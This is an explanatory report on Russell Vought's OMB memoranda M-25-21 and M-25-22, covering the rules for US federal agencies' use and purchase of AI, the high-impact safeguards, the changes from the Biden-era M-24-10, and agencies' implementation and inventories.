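# Russell Vought's OMB memos on how US federal agencies use and buy AI

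## Russell Vought, his office and his approach to regulation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that drafts the president's budget and tells US federal agencies how to manage money, technology and purchasing. On 3 April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, signed two memoranda on artificial intelligence. M-25-21 sets rules for how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. They replaced M-24-10 and M-24-18, which the Biden administration had issued in 2024. Such memoranda, known as M-memos, are numbered instructions from the director that bind executive agencies but not private companies.

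Vought made his name cutting agencies' budgets and repealing their rules, but M-25-21 keeps mandatory safeguards for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This is partly because he inherited most of the structure. Two statutes require OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, an order from Trump's first term sets principles for it, and the order behind the 2025 memos called for OMB to revise the Biden memos rather than withdraw them.

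### From budget aide to OMB director

Vought, born in 1976, learned federal budgeting in Congress. He worked for Senator Phil Gramm and Representative Jeb Hensarling, both of Texas, then for the Republican Study Committee, a caucus of House conservatives, and later became policy director of the House Republican Conference. In 2010 he left to help found Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group. He joined OMB as a senior adviser after Trump won the 2016 election, and the Senate confirmed him as deputy director in February 2018. He became acting director in January 2019 and was director from July 2020 until Trump left office. During the Biden years he founded the Center for Renewing America, a think tank, and wrote a chapter of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's blueprint for the next Republican president. The Senate confirmed him as director again on 6 February 2025, and as of December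 2026 he still holds the post. Until August 2026 he was also acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that oversees lenders.

*What You Should Know About Russ Vought, Trump's Shadow President* (Kroll, 2025) describes Vought as the architect of Trump's plan to fire civil servants, freeze programs and dismantle whole agencies. *DOGE Lives On Through Russell Vought* (Stancil, Scoffield and Lewis, 2026) argues that he quietly made permanent what Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had begun. Both pieces are critical of him and concern the size and reach of government. Neither shows what he thinks an agency should check before it lets software help decide a benefits claim.

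### Why an OMB memo binds an agency

OMB has fewer than 500 employees, but its position within the executive branch gives it leverage. Kroll calls it the choke point for $7 trillion in federal spending and quotes a former official's remark that "every goddam thing in the executive branch goes through OMB." An agency cannot send Congress a budget request until OMB's examiners have reviewed it. One branch of OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews agencies' significant draft regulations before they are published. Other branches set government-wide policy on procurement and information technology, and the federal chief information officer also works at OMB.

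An OMB memo is neither a statute nor a regulation, so the director can issue one without the public comment period that a regulation normally needs. Agencies must follow it because their heads answer to the president, for whom OMB acts, and in many cases because Congress has told OMB to set policy on the subject. A citizen who thinks an agency has ignored a memo can rarely take the matter to court, which leaves enforcement mostly to OMB. A later director can also replace a memo as easily as the last one wrote it, although Congress has limited that freedom for AI.

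### The statutes and orders behind the 2025 memos

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo within 270 days on how agencies acquire and use AI, and to update it every two years for a decade. The memo had to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties and civil rights, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Agencies had to publish plans for complying with it. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, also requires OMB to make agencies keep inventories of their AI uses and to ensure that AI contracts address privacy, civil rights, and the ownership and security of government data.

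Trump had already set out principles for federal AI in Executive Order 13960, which he signed on 3 December 2020 while Vought was director. The order covers civilian agencies' own use of AI and leaves out defense and national security systems. Its nine principles tell agencies to obey the law and respect American values, to use AI for a clear purpose, and to make sure that it works accurately, is secure and can be understood. Agencies must also keep track of who is responsible for each system, monitor it regularly, be open about how they use it, and answer for the results. The order also began the practice of publishing an inventory of AI uses, which Congress later wrote into law. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still lists the 2020 order among Trump's AI orders.

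OMB missed the statutory deadline by about two and a half years. Congress had required the memo by autumn 2021, but OMB issued it, as M-24-10, in March 2024, after President Biden had also required one in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. OMB issued M-24-18, on purchasing, in autumn 2024.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to draw up an AI action plan with officials including the OMB director. It also gave the OMB director 60 days to revise memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary to make them consistent" with the new policy, in coordination with the president's science adviser.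 Vought signed the replacements ten days after the 24 March deadline.

The wording gave Vought considerable discretion. "As necessary" could have meant a light edit or a rewrite, and the clause did not specify which safeguards to keep. But repealing the memos outright would have left OMB without the guidance that the statutes require. How much of the Biden structure survived therefore depended partly on OMB's choices, within limits set by Congress.

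Two later AI orders have given OMB little extra work. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It gave OMB's director 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programs had money available for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. It also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the director on new cyber directives for civilian agencies. Neither task changes the April 2025 memos.

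On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence," or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as AI, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Neither account mentions a task for OMB. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term. The new name does not change the duties in M-25-21, though OMB's next AI memo may well use it.

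### M-21-06: Vought's guidance on private-sector AI

Vought's fullest signed statement on AI regulation is M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). He issued it in his first term, on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election. Trump had required such a memo in a February 2019 order. The memo addresses agencies as regulators of other people's AI, such as a transport agency writing rules for self-driving cars or a health agency deciding how to treat diagnostic software. It explicitly excludes the government's own use of AI. It is therefore evidence of how Vought would treat companies, but only indirect evidence of how he would treat a federal agency that uses AI on the public.

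Vought told agencies that they must avoid actions that needlessly hamper AI innovation, and should turn to new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. His sharpest language concerns precaution, which means holding back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Agencies must not take a precautionary approach that "holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and so denies society their benefits. He acknowledged that narrow, evidence-based rules aimed at specific risks could help American companies compete.

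The memo then sets out ten principles for agencies to weigh:

- public trust in AI
- public participation in rulemaking
- scientific integrity and information quality
- risk assessment and management
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

The detail under these principles mostly favors lighter regulation, though several of the principles themselves could have come from a keen regulator. On risk, Vought wrote that "it is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk," and that agencies should separate acceptable risks from those whose expected costs exceed their expected benefits. Agencies should compare the risks of using an AI system with the risks of not having it. For software that reads X-rays, a regulator would compare its error rate with that of the radiologists who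 read them now, and if the software lowers the overall risk, the rules should presumably permit it. On flexibility, he warned that rules prescribing technical designs would mostly fail because the technology changes too fast, and he preferred rules that set a level of performance. On transparency, agencies should check whether existing law is sufficient before considering new disclosure duties.

The passage on fairness is more balanced. It states that AI may reduce discrimination caused by human subjectivity, but can also introduce bias of its own and produce discriminatory decisions. Agencies were to consider both possibilities, again in comparison with the existing process. The administration's language had changed considerably by July 2025, when Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government.

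An appendix sets out a procedure for applying the principles. The agency first identifies the problem, such as a market failure in which buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. It then asks whether existing federal, state or local rules already deal with the problem, or whether private parties might. If regulation still looks justified, the agency compares the costs and benefits of the alternatives. It measures these in physical units, such as accidents avoided, and in money where it can, and describes the rest in words. It should also consider effects on equity, dignity, privacy and civil liberties. At several points the agency may decide to do something milder than regulate. Vought suggested guidance documents, pilot programs that waive existing rules for particular AI applications, and voluntary technical standards developed by industry.

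Under the memo, agencies could also in some circumstances use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that hindered a national market. Where a uniform national standard was not essential, they should consider not regulating at all. Five years later, the administration challenged the states again, more forcefully.

Law firms that read the memo for their clients considered it moderate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework* (2020) described it as reaffirming the administration's light-touch approach. The law firm Wiley, in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, agreed but noted that parts of the guidance pointed toward more regulation. Wiley also saw the timing as a weakness, because agencies would have to do their planning under a new president.

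Vought had told each agency with regulatory powers to send OMB a plan by 17 May 2021 and to post it online. The plan was to list the agency's legal authority over AI, the AI-related information it collected from regulated firms, the regulatory barriers reported by outside groups, and any AI rules it was considering. By the due date Biden had been president for almost four months. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), posted that August, consists of a statement that the department "has no information in response." The department may have had no AI regulation to report, since it regulates few AI products. But Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not produced a plan. OMB memos formally bind agencies, but Vought left office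 nine weeks after signing this one, and most agencies seem to have dropped it.

### The second-term drive to repeal rules

When Vought returned to OMB, he had a much stronger tool for cutting regulation. In Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January 2025, Trump told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, up from two in the first-term version. The total cost of new regulation for the 2025 fiscal year, after savings from repeals, had to be well below zero, and OMB's director was to issue the guidance and oversee the accounting. Trump exempted rules about agencies' own organization, management and personnel, along with military and immigration matters. A memo on how agencies use AI looks much more like internal management than a rule for business, so the ten-for-one requirement created little direct pressure to cut the safeguards in M-25-21.

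DOGE tried to speed up the repeals with AI. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described a DOGE slide presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool." The software was to compare about 200,000 federal regulations with the underlying statutes and pick out those that the law did not require. DOGE expected about 100,000 to qualify and wanted them repealed by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office. Agency staff would review the tool's output, and the software would then help draft the legal paperwork.

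According to the slides, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and the tool had written all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Vought was then running. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors, misreading the law in places and marking correct regulatory language as going beyond the statute. A White House spokesman replied that no single plan had been approved. The figures are DOGE's own, and the number of sections processed doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. Because the tool belonged to DOGE and not to OMB, it is better evidence of what the administration would try during Vought's tenure than of what he personally designed.

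The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same month, put OMB in charge of working with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal regulations, guidance, memoranda and agreements that unnecessarily hinder the development or deployment of AI. OMB was also to ensure, within the law, that agencies with discretionary money for AI-related programs consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding it, and limit funding where the state's rules might make the award less effective. The plan did not define what kind of climate would count against a state, so much depends on how OMB and the granting agencies interpret the term.

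In December 2025 Trump followed with an order aimed at state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a law firm's briefing for businesses, presents the June 2026 cybersecurity order as building on that one and restating the view that excessive regulation must not stifle AI. The June order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but the Federal Register text makes this voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. The approach to regulating private companies has stayed fairly consistent from M-21-06 to 2026.

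### AI in the 2026 budget request

Vought's budget proposals also reflect his priorities. On 2 May 2025 he sent Congress the president's request for discretionary spending in the 2026 fiscal year, which proposed cutting non-defense programs by $163 billion, or nearly 23 percent. The National Institutes of Health would have lost about $18 billion. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computer science, would have fallen from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Vought proposed keeping the foundation's funding for AI and quantum information research at its existing level.

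Congress rejected most of this request. In January 2026 it gave the National Science Foundation about $8.75 billion, and soon afterwards it gave the National Institutes of Health slightly more than the year before. The request still shows how the administration ranked AI. It wanted to protect AI research while cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, although AI researchers draw on foundation-funded work in mathematics, statistics and cognitive science.

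### What Vought has said himself

None of these texts is a personal statement by Vought about AI. He signed M-21-06 and the 2025 memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22, but presidential orders required all three, and OMB prepared the 2025 pair with the White House science office. The White House announcement of the 2025 memos includes statements from two other officials but none from Vought. Lynne Parker, of the science office, said the memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions." Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for agencies' slow adoption of AI, and promised more public trust as well as efficiency. The announcement also mentions strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

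His recorded remarks about government in general are much more combative. In a recording that Kroll obtained, he boasted that when politicians use the phrase "woke and weaponized," it comes from strategies his side put out. His Project 2025 chapter is a reason for some caution about reading the AI memos in that light. He wrote there that OMB's director should see the job as "the best, most comprehensive approximation of the President's mind." A director who works that way will sign what the president's agenda calls for, whether or not he has thought much about AI himself.

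## What agencies must do before using AI, under memo M-25-21

In OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove internal rules that slow adoption. He also required seven safeguards, called minimum risk management practices, for high-impact AI uses. If an agency cannot meet them for a particular use, it must stop that use. The memo drops several of M-24-10's protections for individuals and gives agency officials more room than M-24-10 did to decide which uses need safeguards.

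### Which agencies and systems the memo covers

The memo covers almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators. It leaves out a few bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission. It applies to AI that an agency builds, buys or has a contractor run on its behalf. It does not apply when an agency regulates or investigates someone else's AI, develops testing standards for general use, or does research that is not meant to produce a tool for the agency.

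The definition of AI covers any system that learns from data, however simple, but not software that only follows rules written by people. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article on both memos, point out that the definition includes logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' risks. Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden memo while working in the White House, and Andrew Selbst is a law professor.

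The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as one for intelligence or military command. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards and the yearly inventory of AI uses, though OMB encourages them to follow the safeguards. The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses or list the main ones in its public strategy, but the safeguards still apply to its ordinary administrative systems. For example, a Defense Department tool that screens civilian job applicants could need all seven safeguards.

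### Officials, plans and deadlines

OMB counted the deadlines from 3 April 2025. In the table, "large agencies" are the 24 departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act.

| Deadline | Agencies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 (60 days) | All | Appoint or keep a Chief AI Officer |
| 2 July 2025 (90 days) | Large | Convene an AI governance board |
| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | Large | Publish an AI strategy |
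| 30 September 2025 (180 days) | All | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency does not use AI or expect to; repeat every two years until 2036 |
| 29 December 2025 (270 days) | All | Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy; write a policy on generative AI |
| 3 April 2026 (365 days) | All except intelligence agencies | Document the safeguards for high-impact uses; publish determinations and waivers |

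The Chief AI Officer must promote AI and oversee its risks. The job includes keeping the inventory, setting up a process for identifying high-impact uses, and arranging independent reviews. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. At large agencies, the deputy secretary chairs the governance board and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights, legal advice, cybersecurity and budgets.

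The strategy is mainly about adoption. It covers the agency's most important uses of AI, the obstacles to further use, and its plans for data, computing and staff. The compliance plan sets out how the agency will follow the memo. Agencies must also share custom-built AI code with one another, with exceptions for reasons such as security and contract restrictions. The inventory is due at least once a year, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate entry for every high-impact use.

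### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the consequences are legal, binding, material or otherwise significant for any of the following: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government resources or services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

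OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact:

- safety functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control
- robots, vehicles and industrial machines that could seriously injure people
- attack or active defense that could seriously injure people
- handling or designing hazardous chemicals and biological agents
- designing or testing equipment whose failure would be dangerous
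- medical diagnosis, treatment, devices and insurance decisions
- access to government buildings and their security
- enforcing sanctions and export controls
- blocking or limiting protected speech
- law enforcement uses, such as identifying suspects or forecasting crime
- risk assessments of foreign nationals, including for asylum and detention
- picking individuals out of a crowd by face or other biometrics
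- deciding on benefits, loans and services, and detecting fraud in them
- hiring, paying, disciplining or reassigning federal employees
- translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis," which the memo does not define. The article "a" before the phrase suggests that a decision can have more than one. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves each decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the result. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that some hiring uses are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

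Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a model that scores each new claim for signs of fraud. If a claim scores above a threshold, the agency holds the payment until an investigator clears the claim. This use is high-impact because fraud detection is on the memo's list and the score alone triggers the hold.

The agency could change the design so that it pays every claim on time and uses the scores only to decide which files investigators open first. It could then argue that the investigators' findings, not the scores, are the principal basis for any action. An official would record this as a determination and notify the Chief AI Officer, and the agency would publish a summary with its reasons. None of the seven safeguards would then apply. The argument would be weak if investigators spent two minutes on each file and nearly always agreed with the model. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the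 determination at any time.

The memo's wording may even let an agency skip that paperwork. The list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official who thinks a score is not a principal basis might conclude that the presumption does not apply. But elsewhere OMB asks for written documentation whenever an official decides that a use in a listed category does not meet the definition. It makes more sense to read the memo as requiring the paperwork in this case too, since a determination would otherwise serve little purpose.

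### The seven minimum practices

If the fraud model is high-impact, the agency must first test it and write a plan for reducing its risks. When a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agency can query the model and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. Staff could run old, settled claims through the model. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims were fraudulent, and the model caught 800 of them but also flagged 5 percent of the honest ones (4,950 claims), about six in seven flagged claims would be legitimate. The memo sets no maximum error rate, and the agency's own officials decide whether this is good enough.

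The agency must also complete an impact assessment before it deploys the model. This has seven parts:

- the model's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data, including any information about groups protected by discrimination law
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harmful ones
- a schedule for reassessment
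- costs and expected savings
- comments from an independent reviewer
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

For the fraud model, the data section may be the hardest to write honestly. If investigators used to look harder at claims from certain neighborhoods, their records will contain more fraud from those places, and a model trained on them will flag claims from there more often. The reviewer must work for the agency but have had no part in developing the model. The reviewer can point out a problem like this, and the official who accepts the risk must see the comments, but the memo gives the reviewer no power to block the model.

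The third practice is ongoing monitoring, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible." After a hurricane, for instance, thousands of people might file hurried, incomplete claims that a model trained on claims from an ordinary year might flag as suspicious. The agency would need some way to notice and correct such errors.

Fourth, the agency must train the people who use the model. Investigators should know what a score means and that, on the figures above, most flagged claims are honest. Fifth, it must provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. For example, the agency might release a held payment automatically after ten days unless an investigator has found grounds to keep holding it.

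Sixth, an agency must give people affected by the model's output access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." An agency can extend an existing appeals process, so this one might adapt its procedure for denied claims to cover held payments. The last practice is to let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and to use it in decisions about the AI. An online form might be enough. The agency could decide that public comment on the design of a fraud detector is not appropriate.

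Such qualifiers apply to monitoring, the fail-safe, appeals and feedback, but not to the duties to test, assess and train. This makes it easier for an agency to do less once a model is running.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The memo does not set a maximum number of people or months for a pilot. Our imaginary agency could try the fraud model in one region for six months, and it might reasonably say that letting claimants opt out of a fraud check is not possible.

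After that, the agency could seek a waiver from one or more practices. Its Chief AI Officer must assess the particular system and find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency might be able to justify waiving public feedback if discussing the model would help fraudsters evade it. Waiving appeals would be harder to justify, though an agency with a large backlog might argue that they unacceptably impede critical operations.

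Agencies must publish a summary of every determination and waiver, as far as law and policy allow, or state that they have none. The memo is less clear about when agencies must report determinations to OMB. Its body requires reports only on request, but its closing table of duties treats them as regular.

If a high-impact use does not comply with the practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. For the fraud model, the agency would switch off the scores and return to its old way of choosing claims to investigate. A claimant cannot use the memo to force the agency to do this, because a footnote states that the memo creates no rights for the public.

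### What changed from M-24-10

The Biden memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required a common set of safeguards for both "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, and several more for "rights-impacting" AI. The table compares the main clauses.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a listed use | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
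| Rebutting the presumption | Chief AI Officer only, after a documented risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official," in writing to the Chief AI Officer |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups; reduce harmful ones; stop using the AI for decisions if unlawful discrimination remains a risk | Describe data on protected groups; plan to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for possible legal violations |
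| Notice | Tell people about AI in services they use, and about adverse decisions that result from it | No such duty |
| Opting out | Human alternative where practicable, except for fraud detection and some other uses | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities; seek public feedback where appropriate | Offer a way to give feedback where appropriate |
| Weighing benefits | Agencies should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Document benefits and impacts; stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
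| Review during use | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, with conditions |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

Merging the categories left agencies with only one determination to make, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. OMB extended two of the extra duties for rights-impacting AI, appeals and a weaker form of public feedback, to all high-impact uses, including those that mainly affect safety. It dropped individual notice and the general right to opt out.

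M-25-21 does not explicitly require two checks for discrimination that M-24-10 did. Under M-24-10, the benefits agency would have had to check whether the fraud model wrongly flagged some demographic groups more than others, and to look for proxies, such as a ZIP code that closely tracks race. Friedler and Selbst note that the new memo drops the words "equity" and "bias" and treats discrimination as a problem only where it is already illegal. They concede that some cuts could be tidying, since the new memo is about 5,000 words shorter, but think OMB probably meant to weaken these protections.

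M-24-10 listed outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" among the sources of risk, while M-25-21 refers only to outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic. Later in April 2025, Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Friedler and Selbst argue that this theory matters especially for algorithms, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

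M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact also leaves out several categories from the 2024 list. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) and FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* both mention the removal of election systems and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. The new list also omits emotion detection, industrial pollution, student admissions and aid, tenant screening, credit scoring, the selection of people for financial audits, and child custody. These uses can still meet the general definition of high-impact AI. For example, a model that decides who gets student aid affects access to education. But an agency that considers such a use low-impact no longer has to explain why in writing.

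The new memo also moves risk decisions down the hierarchy. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, preferably those responsible for the program's results. For the fraud model, that could be the manager whose performance depends on recovering money. That manager knows the program well and would be clearly responsible after signing, but also has a reason to find the risk acceptable. The Chief AI Officer must still approve waivers.

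M-25-21 partly follows Vought's earlier approach to regulation. Like M-21-06, it requires agencies to consider what happens without AI, in this case through an impact assessment that must cover the effects "of using or not using AI." It also calls for the minimum number of requirements necessary for trustworthy use. But it keeps the most restrictive rule in M-24-10, that an agency must stop any use of AI that lacks the required safeguards.

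### Continuity or retreat

Brookings, a think tank, found the continuity between the two administrations' memos more striking than the differences. The memos' text supports this for the Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories, testing, impact assessments and the duty to stop using noncompliant AI. However, Brookings wrongly describes public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement. OMB had already required it in 2024.

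Civil rights and civil liberties groups gave more weight to the cuts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, published the sharpest criticism. Wildgen wrote in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* that the memo left out critical language on civil rights enforcement and transparency. That is largely right about the detailed duties, but agencies must still assess effects on civil rights and monitor for violations. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Goodman (2025) described a U-turn on AI risk. Her article is mainly about the purchasing memo, and the description does not fit M-25-21, which still requires testing and impact assessments.

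The American Civil Liberties Union gave a more mixed assessment. In a coalition letter of March 2025, before the memo came out, the ACLU (2025) had defended both kinds of notice in M-24-10. It later welcomed the memo's retention of several critical safeguards but objected to the loss of express notice of adverse decisions. This assessment matches the memo's text best. Friedler and Selbst similarly conclude that OMB kept the structure but moved away from individual rights and toward managing risk inside agencies.

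The loss of notice matters for the fraud model, because M-24-10 gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that required it. M-25-21 does not require anyone to tell a claimant that a model flagged her claim. If her payment is on hold, she can still ask for human review, and other laws may require the agency to explain the delay, but she may not know that there is a score to challenge. The loss of the opt-out does not affect her, because M-24-10 already excluded fraud detection from it.

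## How agencies have carried out the safeguards

Since M-25-21, agencies have published a good deal about where they use AI and much less about whether the safeguards are in place. In April 2026, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies had also ruled that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact, which exempts them from all seven practices. There is no known public case of OMB making an agency stop a noncompliant use.

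### What an outsider can check

M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish their test results or impact assessments. They must publish strategies and compliance plans, but these mostly describe what they intend to do. The inventories of AI uses that they must also publish are better evidence of what they have done, because agencies answer questions about testing, monitoring, appeals and the other safeguards for each high-impact use.

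A reader can start with the high-impact uses that an agency lists as deployed and look for answers that are blank or "in progress." After 3 April 2026 there should be none, unless the agency has a waiver. A "yes" for monitoring does not show how often the software is wrong. Where an agency marks a use in a listed category as not high-impact, its stated reason should match what the tool does. Old versions of the inventory are worth keeping because agencies change entries during the year. News reports and contract records sometimes reveal a tool that the agency did not list.

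Internal guidance obtained by FedScoop shows that OMB first wanted the 2025 inventories online by 2 December 2025. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved the deadline to 28 January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security published its inventory that day, the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) was online by 6 February, and the Small Business Administration published its inventory in March.

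Agencies post their strategies and compliance plans on their own websites, so it is hard to tell how many met the September 2025 deadline. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has published a strategy, and the Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) cites both a strategy and a compliance plan. Interior posted that policy in February 2026, some weeks after the deadline for such policies, though it may have been in force earlier.

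### The 2025 inventory

OMB's combined inventory for 2025, released in April 2026, covers 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labeled 445 of these high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings counted only 41 agencies with uses, so the other 15 presumably had nothing to list individually. Only about half of the uses (1,818) are deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

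GovExec reports that the number of AI uses grew 105 percent from 2024, while Brookings reports 69 percent, because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses a total of 1,757. Brookings says the 351 riskiest uses made up 16.5 percent of the 2024 inventory, which implies a total of about 2,130. GovExec's total is probably an early count, taken before some agencies had reported. If so, 69 percent is the more accurate growth rate.

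Some of the growth came from wider reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research projects and had not greatly changed its actual use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 51 percent. The Department of Energy's list more than quadrupled, to 340. Officials at both agencies had earlier told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that a clarified definition of research had lowered their 2024 totals (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The two agencies account for roughly 45 percent of the added uses, and some of those may be projects they had left out a year before.

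The inventory also has large gaps. It leaves out the defense, intelligence and research uses that M-25-21 exempts, and according to Brookings, it does not account for DOGE's AI projects either. Agencies report ordinary commercial products only in summary, because OMB considers it impractical to list every instance. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has a second spreadsheet with estimated license counts for each category of use.

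Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major commercial chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If a caseworker starts using one to summarize benefit claims, the agency may have a high-impact use that needs its own entry, but it can add the entry only if someone notices the new use.

### How agencies read "principal basis"

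Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the matched uses that agencies had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting under Biden, 175, or 85 percent, became high-impact under M-25-21. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They downgraded more than half of the 32 because the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved up to high-impact. The new wording has kept most of the old category, at least for tools that already existed.

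Its effect on new tools is harder to measure. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler said officials would find it much easier to decide whether AI is part of a decision at all. She has a point, but her test would also cover many trivial tools, such as one that sorts documents by date before an official reads them.

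Agencies also have a practical reason to prefer a determination to a waiver. A determination exempts a use of AI from all seven practices at once, and an official below the Chief AI Officer can make it.

### OPM's memo on hiring

On 27 August 2026 OPM advised agencies on how to apply the high-impact test to hiring. Its memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, concludes that most common uses are generally not high-impact if officials meet certain conditions.

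| Use of AI | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions | Officials review and adopt the draft, and check hiring criteria against the actual duties of the job |
| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | An official reviews the whole application package and bases the decision on it |
| Recommending or rejecting applicants | The official records an independent conclusion that cites evidence from the application |
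| Scoring and ranking applicants | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the result |
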